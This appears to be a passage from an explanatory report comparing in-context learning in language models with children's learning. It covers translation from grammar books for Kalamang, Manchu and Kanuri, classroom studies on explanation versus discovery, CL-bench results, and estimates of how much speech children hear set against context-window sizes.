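The researchers also tested how much Manchu the models already knew. Throughout the test sentences, dictionary entries and examples, they replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that "amban" became "encep". Most models scored only slightly lower on this enciphered Manchu, which is good evidence that they got the word forms from the context, since nobody had written in it before. DeepSeek-V3's score fell more, perhaps because its Chinese training text contained more Manchu.

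The Manchu study also shows how chrF can undervalue a translation. A model's translation, "From this point forward, wild animals are abundant", scored 24 against the reference "From there onwards beasts were plentiful". Petty and colleagues found the opposite problem with invented languages, where overlap scores were much higher than the share of translations that were completely correct.

Native speakers are easier to recruit for Kanuri, which about 9.7 million people speak in and around north-east Nigeria. Shaw and colleagues recruited three to translate and judge translations. They gave GPT-4.1 a dictionary and either a 373-page grammar or the 2,001 sentence pairs from that grammar. They also asked a linguist who knew little or no Kanuri to translate 102 English sentences into it using the dictionary and grammar. He broke each sentence into grammatical units, looked up the words, found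 the relevant sections of the grammar, and then added the right endings and changed the word order.

In the fluency test, native speakers saw two translations, one from the model or the linguist and one from another native speaker, and chose the more natural one. In the accuracy test, native speakers translated both versions back into English, and an English speaker chose the one closer to the original. A score of 100 would mean the judges picked the model's or linguist's version as often as the native speaker's.

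| Translator and materials | chrF | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and grammar | 17.7 | 8.7 | 21.2 |
| GPT-4.1 with dictionary and sentence pairs | 19.2 | 15.4 | 28.9 |
| Linguist with dictionary and grammar | 19.3 | 11.5 | 26.9 |

The judges' fluency and accuracy scores have standard deviations of 4 to 7 points, so they show no reliable difference between the linguist and the model. All three were poor. One machine translation turned advice to keep away from a person shouting in public into "Whoever constantly investigates where meetings are being held should always be informed."

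Shaw and colleagues infer that grammar books themselves are partly to blame. If the explanations held what a translator needed and the model failed to use it, a trained linguist should have done clearly better. Only one linguist was tested, but his result is evidence against blaming the weakness entirely on models. GPT-4.1 scored 58.2 on Kalamang and under 20 on these Kanuri sentences, partly because the Kanuri sentences were harder. They dealt with things like competitive prices and protective gear for cutting grass, and the model reached 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook.

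### When explanations do help

It is difficult to isolate the effect of an explanation with natural languages, because an example usually shows the same point. In *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025) made new languages by enciphering French and Latin with a method that hid the words but kept the grammatical patterns. They gave GPT-4o-mini the dictionary entries it needed, along with either excerpts from a grammar or only the example sentences in those excerpts. Most of the test words appeared nowhere in the grammar, so the model could not copy the answer from an example.

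The model got 15% of plural nouns in the invented languages exactly right with the examples and 66% with the full excerpts. The advantage shrank quickly as the grammar became more complicated. Accuracy was 31% when the model had to make a masculine noun and adjective plural, and 3% for feminine ones, which needed an extra step because the dictionary listed adjectives in the masculine. On the Latin-based languages, accuracy was 3% or lower.

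Petty and colleagues removed the examples. They wrote grammars as lists of paired rules, each stating how a phrase in one language corresponds to a phrase in another. A rule might place the verb before its object in the first language and after it in the second, as when "I open the box" becomes "watashi wa hako wo akemasu" in Japanese. The grammars used invented words, which could not have been in any model's training data. GPT-5 translated almost perfectly when the grammar was very small and the sentences were short.

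GPT-5's accuracy fell sharply as the grammars approached several thousand rules, about the size Petty and colleagues think a human language would need. Changing the word order had almost no effect on accuracy, but verb endings lowered it, especially when only the target language had them. Writing the target language in Hebrew letters with vowel marks reduced accuracy to zero, although the rules were otherwise the same. In many of its errors, GPT-5 chose the wrong word from the right vocabulary or left a word untranslated. It could evidently follow the rules, but it was unreliable at finding and reproducing the right item in a long list.

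These results conflict with Aycock and colleagues' broader suggestion that models cannot use explanations for translation, but the studies differ in several ways. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and Petty and colleagues' rules are far tidier than a descriptive grammar. Explanations also matter more when no example contains the form a translator needs. The Kalamang examples and word list covered enough of the short test sentences that a model could translate them fairly well without the rules.

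### Newer models and invented vocabularies

The Kalamang scores above come from models released between 2023 and 2025, so they do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do with the same book. The most informative recent Kalamang result comes from a small model that had extra training in using reference materials.

Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights to translate little-documented languages other than Kalamang, with dictionary entries, sentence pairs and grammar passages in its context. They rewarded each translation according to its chrF score. The model's score for translating into Kalamang rose from 25.6 to 34.6, although it never saw Kalamang in this training. When they instead trained the model to reproduce the correct translations, it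 improved more on the training languages but less on Kalamang, and it got worse on four other unseen languages.

Part of the skill of using a grammar book can therefore come from training on other languages. The model still relied mostly on the dictionary and the sentence pairs. When Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested it without the dictionary, its score for translating into Kalamang dropped by 8.4 points. The score dropped by 7.3 points when they left out the sentence pairs, and by 1.5 when they left out the grammar passages.

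Other work also suggests that vocabulary is the main obstacle. *DISCO* (2026) describes a system that splits long material among several copies of a model. To translate an eight-word Kalamang phrase, the system looks up the words in three small groups. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a model trained on artificial Kalamang sentences made from the grammar book. The model's most common failure is to repeat words or invent unrelated content when given a word it has not learned.

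How much a word list helps depends on what the model already knows. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 21 constructed languages, including Esperanto and Klingon. Some of these languages adapt their vocabulary from natural ones, so anyone who knows English and a little French can easily guess the meaning of Interlingua's "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal". Others invent their words, as in Kotava's "Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf". Giving Qwen3.5-9B the closest dictionary entry for each word raised its chrF++ score for translation into English by an average of 9.8 points for languages with invented words and 5.1 points for languages built from natural ones. For OLMo-2-13B, the gains were 8.2 and 6.2 points.

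The same study allows a rough comparison with learning by updating a model's weights. Training Qwen3.5-9B on about a million tokens of sentence pairs raised its score for translating into English by an average of 50 points for Klingon and Quenya, which both have invented vocabularies. This was five times the gain from a word list, but the comparison is uneven because a word list contains no grammar and the training used far more material. Jeong and colleagues also tested newer large models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, without a grammar book. These models generally did better than the smaller ones, but many constructed languages have websites and fan communities that could have supplied training data.

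### What is new to the model and what it borrows

A model that reads about Kalamang learns facts it had no way to infer beforehand, such as that "bal" means "dog" and that "=at" marks an object. This is especially clear for the enciphered languages, because their word forms did not exist before the experiments.

However, a model has already learned most of what these forms express. It has learned what an object is from English and many other languages, some of which also mark objects with an ending. Its training included languages that put the verb after its object, which Petty and colleagues estimate make up 40% to 43% of the world's languages. It has also learned what a gloss is and what translating involves. And it has learned that dogs eat fish and fish seldom eat dogs, so it could guess much of the example sentence from a word list. Tanzer and colleagues give a similar case, in which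 the retrieved words were largely enough to guess the translation. Adding grammatical information made the result more faithful but more awkward.

By the grades of novelty described earlier, learning Kalamang from a book mostly involves new facts, with some new combinations. The combinations are harder because a translator has to choose the right stem, attach the right ending and put the words in the right order, all at once. Evidence from enciphered French suggests that early models often failed when they had to combine several such steps. None of these tests required a model to learn a concept it could not already express in English.

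### Comparison with a linguist and a child

The closest human counterpart is an adult who studies a language from books. Both the Kalamang learner and the Kanuri linguist started with a native language, knowledge of grammar and practice in using reference works, as the models did. Adults can learn a good deal this way. *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests models with an invented language, Camlang, on the premise that people can reliably learn a grammatical system from explicit rules. On the Kalamang and Kanuri tests, the models of 2024 and 2025 did roughly as well as one adult working from the same materials.

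Writing a grammar from fieldwork is much harder than translating with one. Before Visser's grammar existed, someone had to find speakers, record them, work out where one word ended and the next began, propose rules and check them against new sentences. The models received the finished analysis, so their scores show how well they can apply a description of a language but don't show whether they could produce one.

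A child who grows up among Kalamang speakers starts with even less. The child has no other language to translate into and no explanations in English, and has to learn what fish and dogs are while learning the words for them. But unlike the models, the child spends years with people who talk about whatever is going on around them and respond when the child speaks (a later section compares the amounts of language involved). Tanzer and colleagues describe their task as closer to learning a second language than to acquiring a first.

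A child learns to follow and join a conversation without a book, whereas these experiments tested only written translation, sentence by sentence, with the reference materials in the context. For a closer test of first-language learning, researchers could give a model Kalamang speech and video of the situations in which people used it, with no English, and then check whether it could respond sensibly in Kalamang. Even then, unlike a child learning a first language, the model would already know other languages from pretraining.

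## Learning from explanations versus learning from examples

In the Kalamang experiments, the grammar book's examples helped models far more than its explanations did. In teaching experiments, children often learn better from explanation than from being left to work things out alone. These results conflict less than they seem to, because good teachers combine explanations with examples.

### Teaching children by telling and showing

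To find out whether a steeper ramp makes a ball roll further, a child has to compare two ramps that differ only in steepness. Many children change the surface or the ball as well, and then can't tell which change made the difference. *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (David Klahr and Milena Nigam, 2004) compared two ways of teaching this principle to 112 American third and fourth graders, mostly aged eight to ten.

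In Klahr and Nigam's study, two groups of children spent the same amount of time with the same ramps. In one group, a teacher showed the children good and bad experiments, asked whether each would let them tell for sure what made a difference, and explained why. Children in the other group designed their own experiments, with no examples, explanations or feedback. Klahr and Nigam counted a child as a master if at least three of the child's next four experiments changed only one thing. Excluding the few children who could already do this, 77% of the taught group became masters, compared with 23% of the other group.

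The children later judged other pupils' science-fair posters. Those who had mastered the principle did equally well whichever group they came from, so children who had found it for themselves showed no deeper understanding of it. The result does not isolate the effect of explanation, because the taught group also saw examples. The discovery group also got less help than pupils get in most discovery lessons.

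David Dean and Deanna Kuhn (2007) followed fourth-graders for longer in *Direct Instruction vs. Discovery: The Long View*. Some children were taught the principle in a lesson, some practised on problems over about ten weeks without the lesson, and some did both. Children who had only the lesson fell behind those who practised. So an explanation can teach a rule quickly without ensuring that a child still uses it months later.

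A worked example is partway between an explanation and an ordinary example, because it shows each step of a solution. For instance, a worked example of solving c(a + b) = f for a might show that dividing by c gives a + b = f/c, and that subtracting b then gives a = f/c − b. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) compared two groups of Australian pupils aged about 14. One group alternated between studying worked examples and solving similar problems, while the other had to solve all the problems themselves. The pupils who studied worked examples finished the lesson much sooner. They then solved new problems of the same structure faster and with fewer errors, but had no advantage on problems with a different structure.

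Sweller argues that beginners who search for the next step have little attention left to notice what kind of problem they are solving. A meta-analysis of 55 studies by Christina Barbieri and colleagues (2023) found that worked examples in mathematics had an average benefit of 0.48 standard deviations, which would put the average learner with worked examples above about 68% of those without. The benefit was smaller in studies that also prompted learners to explain the examples to themselves.

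Instruction can also discourage children from looking further. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Elizabeth Bonawitz, Patrick Shafto and colleagues gave 85 children aged about four to six a toy with several hidden functions, including a squeaker and a light. For one group, an adult said she would show them how the toy worked and then made it squeak. For a second group, she appeared to discover the squeak by accident. For a third, she gave the same demonstration as for the first group but broke off right after it, and for a fourth, she showed them nothing. The children who saw the full lesson played with the toy for less time and found fewer of its other functions.

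After the uninterrupted demonstration, the children reasonably but wrongly inferred that the toy had no other functions. A helpful adult who knew of more functions would probably have shown those too, so her stopping was evidence that there were none. The interrupted demonstration gave no such evidence, because she might have been about to show more.

In *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, Louis Alfieri and colleagues (2011) combined 164 studies of learners of various ages. Across 580 comparisons, explicit instruction outperformed unassisted discovery by 0.38 standard deviations. But discovery with help, such as feedback, worked examples or requests for explanations, outperformed other forms of instruction by 0.30 standard deviations across 360 comparisons. The benefit of discovery evidently depends on learners getting enough help to discover the right thing.

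### Why the best order depends on prior knowledge

Teachers can explain a method before pupils try it or let them try first. *When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur, 2021) compared these orders across 53 studies. Pupils who tried first did better by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. The results leaned toward explaining first for pupils in second to fifth grade and for general skills that apply across subjects. Both exceptions apply to Klahr and Nigam's study.

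A likely reason is that a failed attempt helps only someone who can learn from it. A teenager who knows about averages can invent a rough measure of how consistent a footballer is and see that it gives silly answers for some players. A formal definition of standard deviation then solves a problem the teenager already understands. An eight-year-old who changes three things about a ramp at once may see nothing wrong, because the ball still rolls and one ramp still does better than the other.

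Worked examples also become less useful as learners improve. Slava Kalyuga and colleagues (2001) taught trade apprentices to program electrical equipment. The apprentices learned more from worked examples at first, but solving problems worked better once they had more experience, because reading through steps they already knew wasted effort.

Models usually start with a lot of prior knowledge, as an experienced apprentice does. However, an ordinary prompt contains finished examples and no attempts by the model. The nearest equivalent to trying first is a series of attempts with feedback, which a later section covers.

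### What instructions and demonstrations do inside a model

In the Bayesian account given earlier, an instruction and a set of examples are two kinds of evidence about the task. In the film-review case, the sentence "Label each film by whether it suits children" could replace the eight examples, provided the model had learned what those words mean. Examples are more useful for tasks that are hard to describe, such as copying a writer's style.

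If instructions and examples only identified a task, a model might represent the task the same way whichever it received. Guy Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Different Prompting Methods Yield a Common Task Representation in Language Models?* using function vectors, which other researchers had developed for examples. A function vector is a list of numbers taken from a model's activations. Adding it to the activations for a different prompt can make the model perform the task.

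To find the vector for "give the opposite", researchers run a model on many prompts containing pairs such as "tall, short". They record the average output of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. They then identify the heads whose average outputs most help restore the right answer when the pairs in a prompt are scrambled, and add those outputs together. If they insert the sum while the model processes "hot" with no examples, the model becomes more likely to produce "cold".

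Davidson and colleagues extracted vectors from short written instructions in a similar way. These vectors also improved the model's accuracy without examples, but they came from partly different attention heads. The researchers concluded that instructions and demonstrations work through only partly overlapping mechanisms and do not produce a common task representation, at least in the form that function vectors capture. Since each may contribute something the other does not, there is some reason to supply both. The tasks were simple, though, and it is unclear how far the result extends to a 40-page rulebook.

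Explanations can also be attached to examples. In *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2022) added a sentence or more to each example in 40 difficult tasks, explaining why its answer was right. The explanations improved the performance of their largest model, which had 280 billion weights, but not that of smaller ones. They also helped more than control texts such as scrambled explanations or explanations belonging to other examples, so the benefit came from the link between an example and its explanation, not just from a longer prompt. Explanations the researchers adjusted by hand, using a small set of test questions, helped considerably more than unadjusted ones.

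Larger context windows later let developers give a model hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a handful. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reported that doing this with Gemini 1.5 Pro produced large gains on a wide range of tasks. With enough examples, the model could overcome pretraining biases that remained after only a few, and it sometimes did about as well as a fine-tuned model.

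The model may have made these gains without working out a rule from all the examples together. Amanda Bertsch and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, also found that accuracy kept rising with up to thousands of examples on some datasets. But most of the improvement remained when the model could not combine information across the whole set. They concluded that the model benefited mainly from being able to consult examples similar to the current question. This fits the success of a few well-chosen sentences in the Kalamang test. By contrast, a child who has grasped the rule about ramps no longer needs to remember a similar pair of ramps.

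### CL-bench

The experiments above used short instructions, simple tasks or a single language. CL-bench, which the Chinese company Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, tests whether models can learn from long, specialised documents. The best model in the original tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of tasks. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, July 2026) reports a best result of 28.14%, using GPT-5.1 with extra steps for finding and checking rules. The models in these studies date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may score much higher.

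Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark from 500 contexts written by experts, with 1,899 tasks. The experts invented material, altered real material or used obscure and very recent sources. One context might contain the laws of a fictional country, and another the manual for a drone delivery system. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write. The average input is 10,400 tokens long and the longest is 65,000. About half of the tasks depend on the solutions to earlier tasks in the same context.

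When Dou and colleagues removed the contexts, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks, which is good evidence that the answers were not already in its weights. As with Kalamang, the model still relies on abilities it already had, which the researchers acknowledge.

Ten models solved 17.2% of tasks on average with the contexts present. The table gives the results for four kinds of context.

| Kind of context | Average input in tokens | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
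|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist knowledge, such as finance or law | 8,300 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rule systems, such as games or programming languages | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures, such as product manuals | 8,500 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Discovery from data and simulation | 16,700 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

In the first three categories, the model has to apply information stated in the context. In the last, it has to infer a law from data or work out what would happen in a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues attribute the lower scores there to the difficulty of induction, or inferring a general rule from particular cases.

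The more detailed results make that explanation less certain. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data. Most models scored below 11% on simulated environments, where the difficulty may come as much from tracking many changes as from finding a law. Most models also solved fewer than 15% of the tasks on new mathematical systems, even though the context gave them the rules. Every model solved more than 29% of the legal and regulatory tasks, which often involve finding and applying a particular provision.

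Input length is another possible cause. The discovery tasks had the longest inputs on average, and across the whole benchmark, scores fell as inputs grew longer. Nobody has separated the effect of length from the effect of induction on these tasks.

### How strict scoring affects the results

CL-bench tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements each, and a model must meet all of a task's requirements to solve it. A requirement might be that the model gives a particular figure or refuses an unsafe request. Another language model, GPT-5.1 in the original study, judges whether the answer meets each one.

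This strict scoring understates the quality of the answers. Zhong and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, set to a medium level of reasoning, met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. A model with a 96% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would still solve only about half of the tasks, because 0.96 to the power of 16.6 is 0.51. Strict scoring is reasonable for some uses, such as a legal filing or a drone's flight plan, where a single omission can matter a great deal, but it measures reliability as well as learning.

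The choice of judge may matter too. Dou and colleagues found that two other models agreed with GPT-5.1's judgements more than 90% of the time, and people who checked 100 of its judgements found over 90% of them accurate. But even if two judges disagreed on only one task in ten, one could report that a model solved 20% of tasks while the other reported anything from 10% to 30%. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) used the newer GPT-5.4 as judge, and the five models tested with full contexts scored between 1.7% and 6.6%. The paper suggests that strict judging may partly explain these low scores, along with formatting errors by GPT-5.4, which was also one of the models tested. Scores from studies with different judges are therefore not comparable.

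### Which requirements models miss

Zhong and colleagues divided the requirements into those about an answer's content and local rules for producing it. In their example, a model must find anomalies in a stream of events, and the context includes a rule that the log must contain a specific warning label if an event number is missing. A model that detects the missing number but omits the label has analyzed the data correctly but still fails the task.

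GPT-5.1 failed 281 tasks by a single requirement, and in 75.3% of these cases the missed requirement was a local rule. Local rules are the most common kind of requirement in the benchmark, but they make up only 55.4% of the total. The model had nearly always been given the rule it broke, since 95.5% of the missed rules could be traced to the user's question or the context, where they were usually stated explicitly. Only 23.3% could be inferred from the question alone.

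The model could also find most of these rules when asked to look for them. Zhong and colleagues had GPT-5.1 list its obligations before answering, write a draft, check the draft against the list and repair any violations. The lists covered 94.4% of the local rules used in scoring, which the model had not seen. This procedure raised GPT-5.1's share of tasks solved from 22.55% to 28.14% and Gemini 3 Pro's score from 16.1% to 22.3%. Lists taken from other tasks lowered performance below the ordinary level, so the improvement depended on having the right rules, not just on more computation.

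Even with the lists, GPT-5.1 failed more than 70% of the tasks. Finding a rule and following it are evidently separate difficulties, and both are separate from understanding the content. Dou and colleagues' analysis of errors also points to more than one cause. Among GPT-5.1's failed answers, 55% ignored something in the context, 62% misused something in it and 35% had the wrong format. (Many answers had several faults.)

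Listing rules should help less when the context contains none. In *Compile, Don't Memorize*, Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar procedure on four openly available models. Their system turns each context into a structured list of rules and exact terms, writes small programs to check the model's draft against the list, and prompts the model to correct violations.

| Model | All tasks, ordinary prompt | All tasks, rule list | Discovery tasks, ordinary prompt | Discovery tasks, rule list |
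|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 15.4% | 21.4% | 12.1% | 11.6% |
| GLM-5 | 16.1% | 21.2% | 10.1% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.0% | 17.7% | 11.6% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 11.9% | 12.4% | 10.6% | 4.5% |

All four models solved more tasks overall but fewer discovery tasks. There are only 199 discovery tasks, and Kimi solved one fewer while Qwen solved about 12 fewer. Zhong and colleagues' procedure, however, raised GPT-5.1's score on discovery tasks by three points. The evidence is too mixed to show that listing rules harms induction, but the large gains came from tasks where the rules were already written down.

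*DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a newer test, measures how well models can work out unfamiliar physical laws. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 26.4% of first attempts, and on half of the problems when it had five attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 21.7% of first attempts, up from 0.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. Induction is improving quickly, at least on this kind of problem. GPT-5.5 also had a smaller prediction error than Claude Opus 4.7 but a slightly lower score for its explanations, so a model can predict a system's behaviour well without giving the best account of the law behind it.

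### Whether children and models fail in the same place

Pupils in Klahr and Nigam's study mostly failed to discover a rule but could use it after a short lesson. The difference was less clear in CL-bench, where models did worse when they had to infer laws but also failed most tasks in which the context stated the rules.

Much of this difference comes from what the tests required. The children had to learn one rule and apply it correctly three times out of four. CL-bench requires a model to meet more than a dozen requirements, often after finding them in thousands of words, and the model fails if it misses one. GPT-5.1 met 76% of its requirements, close to the children's standard of three out of four.

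Younger children sometimes fail to follow a rule they know. In *An Age-Related Dissociation between Knowing Rules and Using Them*, Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanja Rapus (1996) asked three-year-olds to sort cards by one feature, such as colour, and then to switch to another, such as shape. Many kept sorting by the first feature even though they could correctly answer questions about the new rule. GPT-5.1 similarly broke rules that it could list when asked. The causes may well differ, since the three-year-olds had trouble dropping a rule they had just practised, while the model more often seems to miss one requirement among many. A closer parallel is a model that keeps giving film reviews their usual labels after its examples have flipped them.

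The preschoolers explored the toy less because they reasonably took the adult's demonstration to be complete. This effect may have no parallel in models. None of these model experiments tested whether a partial explanation makes a model less likely to notice a pattern that the explanation leaves out.

CL-bench also has no human scores, although Dou and colleagues describe learning from context as something people do naturally. The experts who wrote the contexts could not serve as a baseline because they already knew the answers, and other people might lack the background to understand the material. A fair comparison would teach older pupils and models the same short, invented set of rules by stating the rules, giving examples or doing both. Scoring each requirement separately would show whether a learner had failed to infer a rule or had understood it but left something out.

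## How much a child takes in and how much a context window holds

In a single lesson, a child can learn to run a fair test with two ramps, but most childhood learning draws on years of talk, sight and play. Talk is the easiest of these to compare with a context window, because researchers have recorded it and counted the words.

### Speech around young children

Betty Hart and Todd Risley made the best-known count of the words young children hear. Observers recorded 42 families in Kansas City for an hour a month, from when the children were seven to nine months old until they turned three, and transcribed the recordings. *The Early Catastrophe* (2003), an excerpt from Hart and Risley's 1995 book, reports that children heard an average of 2,153 words an hour in professional families, 1,251 in working-class families and 616 in families on welfare. Assuming about 100 waking hours a week, Hart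 and Risley estimated totals of roughly 45 million, 26 million and 13 million words over four years. The difference between the highest and lowest totals became famous as the "30-million-word gap".

Hart and Risley's 30-million-word gap comes from comparing 13 professional families with six families on welfare. Dailey and Bergelson (2021), in *Language input to infants of different socioeconomic statuses*, note that all six welfare families were Black and only one of the professional families was, which makes it hard to separate income from other differences between communities. Hart and Risley also counted only what one parent said to the child. Dailey and Bergelson combined 19 studies of nearly 2,000 children and found that children in poorer families heard less speech addressed to them, but the difference was much smaller than 30 million words. Studies that counted all the speech around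 a child found no difference.

*Language Does Matter* (Sperry, Sperry and Miller, 2018) reports that caregivers in a low-income Black community in the American South addressed 1,838 words an hour to their children, about three times Hart and Risley's figure for welfare families. *Language Matters* (Golinkoff, Hoff and colleagues, 2018) defends the existence of the word gap, arguing that children learn language from good speech directed to them and that overheard talk is irrelevant. Any total for the words a child takes in therefore depends on whose speech it includes.

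Day-long recordings capture the speech around a child without an observer in the room. For *The LENA Natural Language Study* (Gilkerson and Richards, 2008), 329 children aged two months to four years, from the Denver area, wore a small recorder in a vest pocket, and software estimated how many words nearby adults spoke. The average was 12,297 words in a 12-hour day, with a standard deviation of 6,462, and did not rise with age. Gilkerson, Richards and colleagues analysed 3,213 such recordings in *Mapping the Early Language Environment* (2017) and again found that adult word counts stayed level after early infancy.

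The software can overcount words. Lehet, Arjmandi and colleagues (2020), in *Circumspection in using automated measures*, compared its counts with human counts of recordings from 23 families and found that the software's were 47% too high on average. Many of the children in that sample had hearing loss, so the error may differ elsewhere. If the same error applied generally, the true daily figure would be about 8,400 words.

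The amount of adult talk children hear also varies widely between families. *How many words are Australian children hearing in the first year of life?* gives a mean of 16,846 adult words for 227 six-month-olds, with a range from 2,958 to 39,583. Social class may explain little of this variation, since Bergelson and colleagues (2023) found in *Everyday language input and production in 1,001 children from six continents* that class did not predict how much adult talk children heard.

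In some communities adults rarely talk to small children. Alejandrina Cristia and colleagues (2019) observed Tsimane families, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, and found that people spent less than a minute of each daylight hour talking to any one child under four. Marisa Casillas and colleagues (2020) recorded ten children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico, who heard about 3.6 minutes of speech directed at them per hour. The children still babbled, spoke their first words and began combining words at roughly the usual ages. Either children need little directed speech or they learn a lot from talk meant for other people.

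### Converting words to tokens

A million-token window holds about 750,000 words, at three quarters of a word per token. A child who hears 12,300 words a day takes in that many in about 61 days. Over ten years, the child hears about 45 million words, or 60 million tokens, which would fill 60 windows.

Other estimates of the daily rate change the result. Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, gives a rough upper bound of a million words a month and a lower bound of 100,000. His later paper, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026), uses a rate of 1,537 words spoken to children per hour, averaged over 42 children whose speech was transcribed by hand.

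| Estimate of speech heard | Words a day | Days to fill a million tokens | Windows in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 32,900 | 23 | 160 |
| Hand-transcribed speech to children | 18,400 | 41 | 90 |
| Day-long recordings | 12,300 | 61 | 60 |
| Day-long recordings, less 47% overcount | 8,400 | 90 | 41 |
| Lower bound | 3,300 | 228 | 16 |

The hand-transcribed rate is higher than the rate from day-long recordings, even though the recorders also pick up talk between adults. Parents tend to talk more when they know someone is watching, and short visits may fall during livelier hours, so the lower rate is probably closer to that of an ordinary day.

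The conversion from words to tokens is also uncertain. Frank's 2026 paper used 24 million words of transcribed talk with children, which came to about 47 million tokens. At that ratio of about two tokens per word, a million-token window holds only six weeks of speech.

Window sizes have grown quickly. GPT-3's 2,048 tokens would hold about an hour and a half of talk. Meta advertised a window of 10 million tokens for its Llama 4 Scout model in 2025, which would hold 20 months, so ten years would need six of them. (How much of such a window a model can use is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

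The ten-year totals assume that children hear as much at nine as at two, although the recordings stop at age four. They also leave out reading. Frank estimates that reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, more than twice the 4.5 million a year from speech in the day-long recordings. His upper bound for a literate 20-year-old is about 400 million words, or more than 500 context windows. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) gives a similar figure of 350 million by college age, but notes that human and model "tokens" are not alike, because people meet words in a rich setting and a text model gets only the words.

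### The gap between childhood and pretraining

In pretraining, by contrast, a model takes in far more language than a child does. GPT-3's training data was about 500 billion tokens. At 12,300 words a day, a person would need about 83,000 years to hear that much. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, gives a similar figure of 92,000 years. Ten trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a more recent model, would take about 1.7 million years. These figures measure how much text developers used, which may be far more than a model needs to learn grammar.

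Researchers test that possibility by training models on amounts of language closer to a child's. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a competition that limited training data to 100 million words. The organisers assumed that children hear two to seven million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by age 12.

In 2023 Frank estimated that large language models train on 1,000 to 100,000 times as much language as a child receives. Even a child who hears relatively little language can learn a new board game at school. He wrote that models trained on as much text as a person receives could at best produce incoherent continuations and showed no in-context learning. He suggested three explanations for the gap, which could all be true: evolution has prepared the brain, children connect words with what they see and touch, and people respond to what children say and do. Part of the gap may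 also come from testing, because researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of support and give models hard ones.

Frank's 2026 paper adds that children become more efficient as they go. He used checklists on which the parents of 1,841 children, aged eight months to three years and learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, marked the words their child could say. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power κ:

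odds ∝ (age)^κ

If every hearing of a word counted equally, κ would be 1, and the odds would rise by a third between 18 and 24 months. The fitted values of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. With κ at 12, the odds rise about 32-fold over the same six months. The version with κ fixed at 1 fitted badly, predicting that children would not say some words until age 21, although they say them by three.

He then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of conversation with children, roughly what a three-year-old might have heard. The models' κ stayed around 1. Each doubling of the data cut the error that more data could still remove by about a fifth, no matter how much the model had already seen.

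The result is strong evidence that children's word learning speeds up, but weaker evidence about why, because memory and processing speed also improve as the brain matures, and parents can tick a word only once the child can pronounce it. Some of the speed-up probably still comes from using known words to work out new ones. In Frank's example, a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a few years later repeats "ibex" the day after a trip to the zoo. A pretrained model that uses "tebbin" after one definition is more like the preschooler than the toddler. Frank measured learning during training, so his results don't show whether learning within a context also speeds up.

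### What the eyes send to the brain

Speech is a small part of what reaches a child. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who argues that AI systems should learn from video, makes the case with a multiplication. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each fibre carries one byte a second, then

58 million seconds × 2 million fibres × 1 byte a second ≈ 1.15 × 10^14 bytes

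*A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, in The Next Web, compares this with his estimate that all the text on the internet also comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read.

The total scales with the assumed rate per fibre. Tho Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records a version of LeCun's sum that uses 10 bytes a second and gives 10^15 bytes. Physiological evidence supports the lower rate. Kristin Koch and colleagues (2006) measured signals in guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits a second, or 1.25 million bytes, which is close to LeCun's million bytes per eye.

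People act on far less information than they take in. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), surveyed tasks from typing to memory contests and found that people perform them at about 10 bits a second. For example, a fast typist makes about ten keystrokes a second, and each letter of English carries about one bit because the preceding letters make it fairly predictable. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this measure excludes actions that don't change the text, such as pressing a key harder or blinking between keystrokes.

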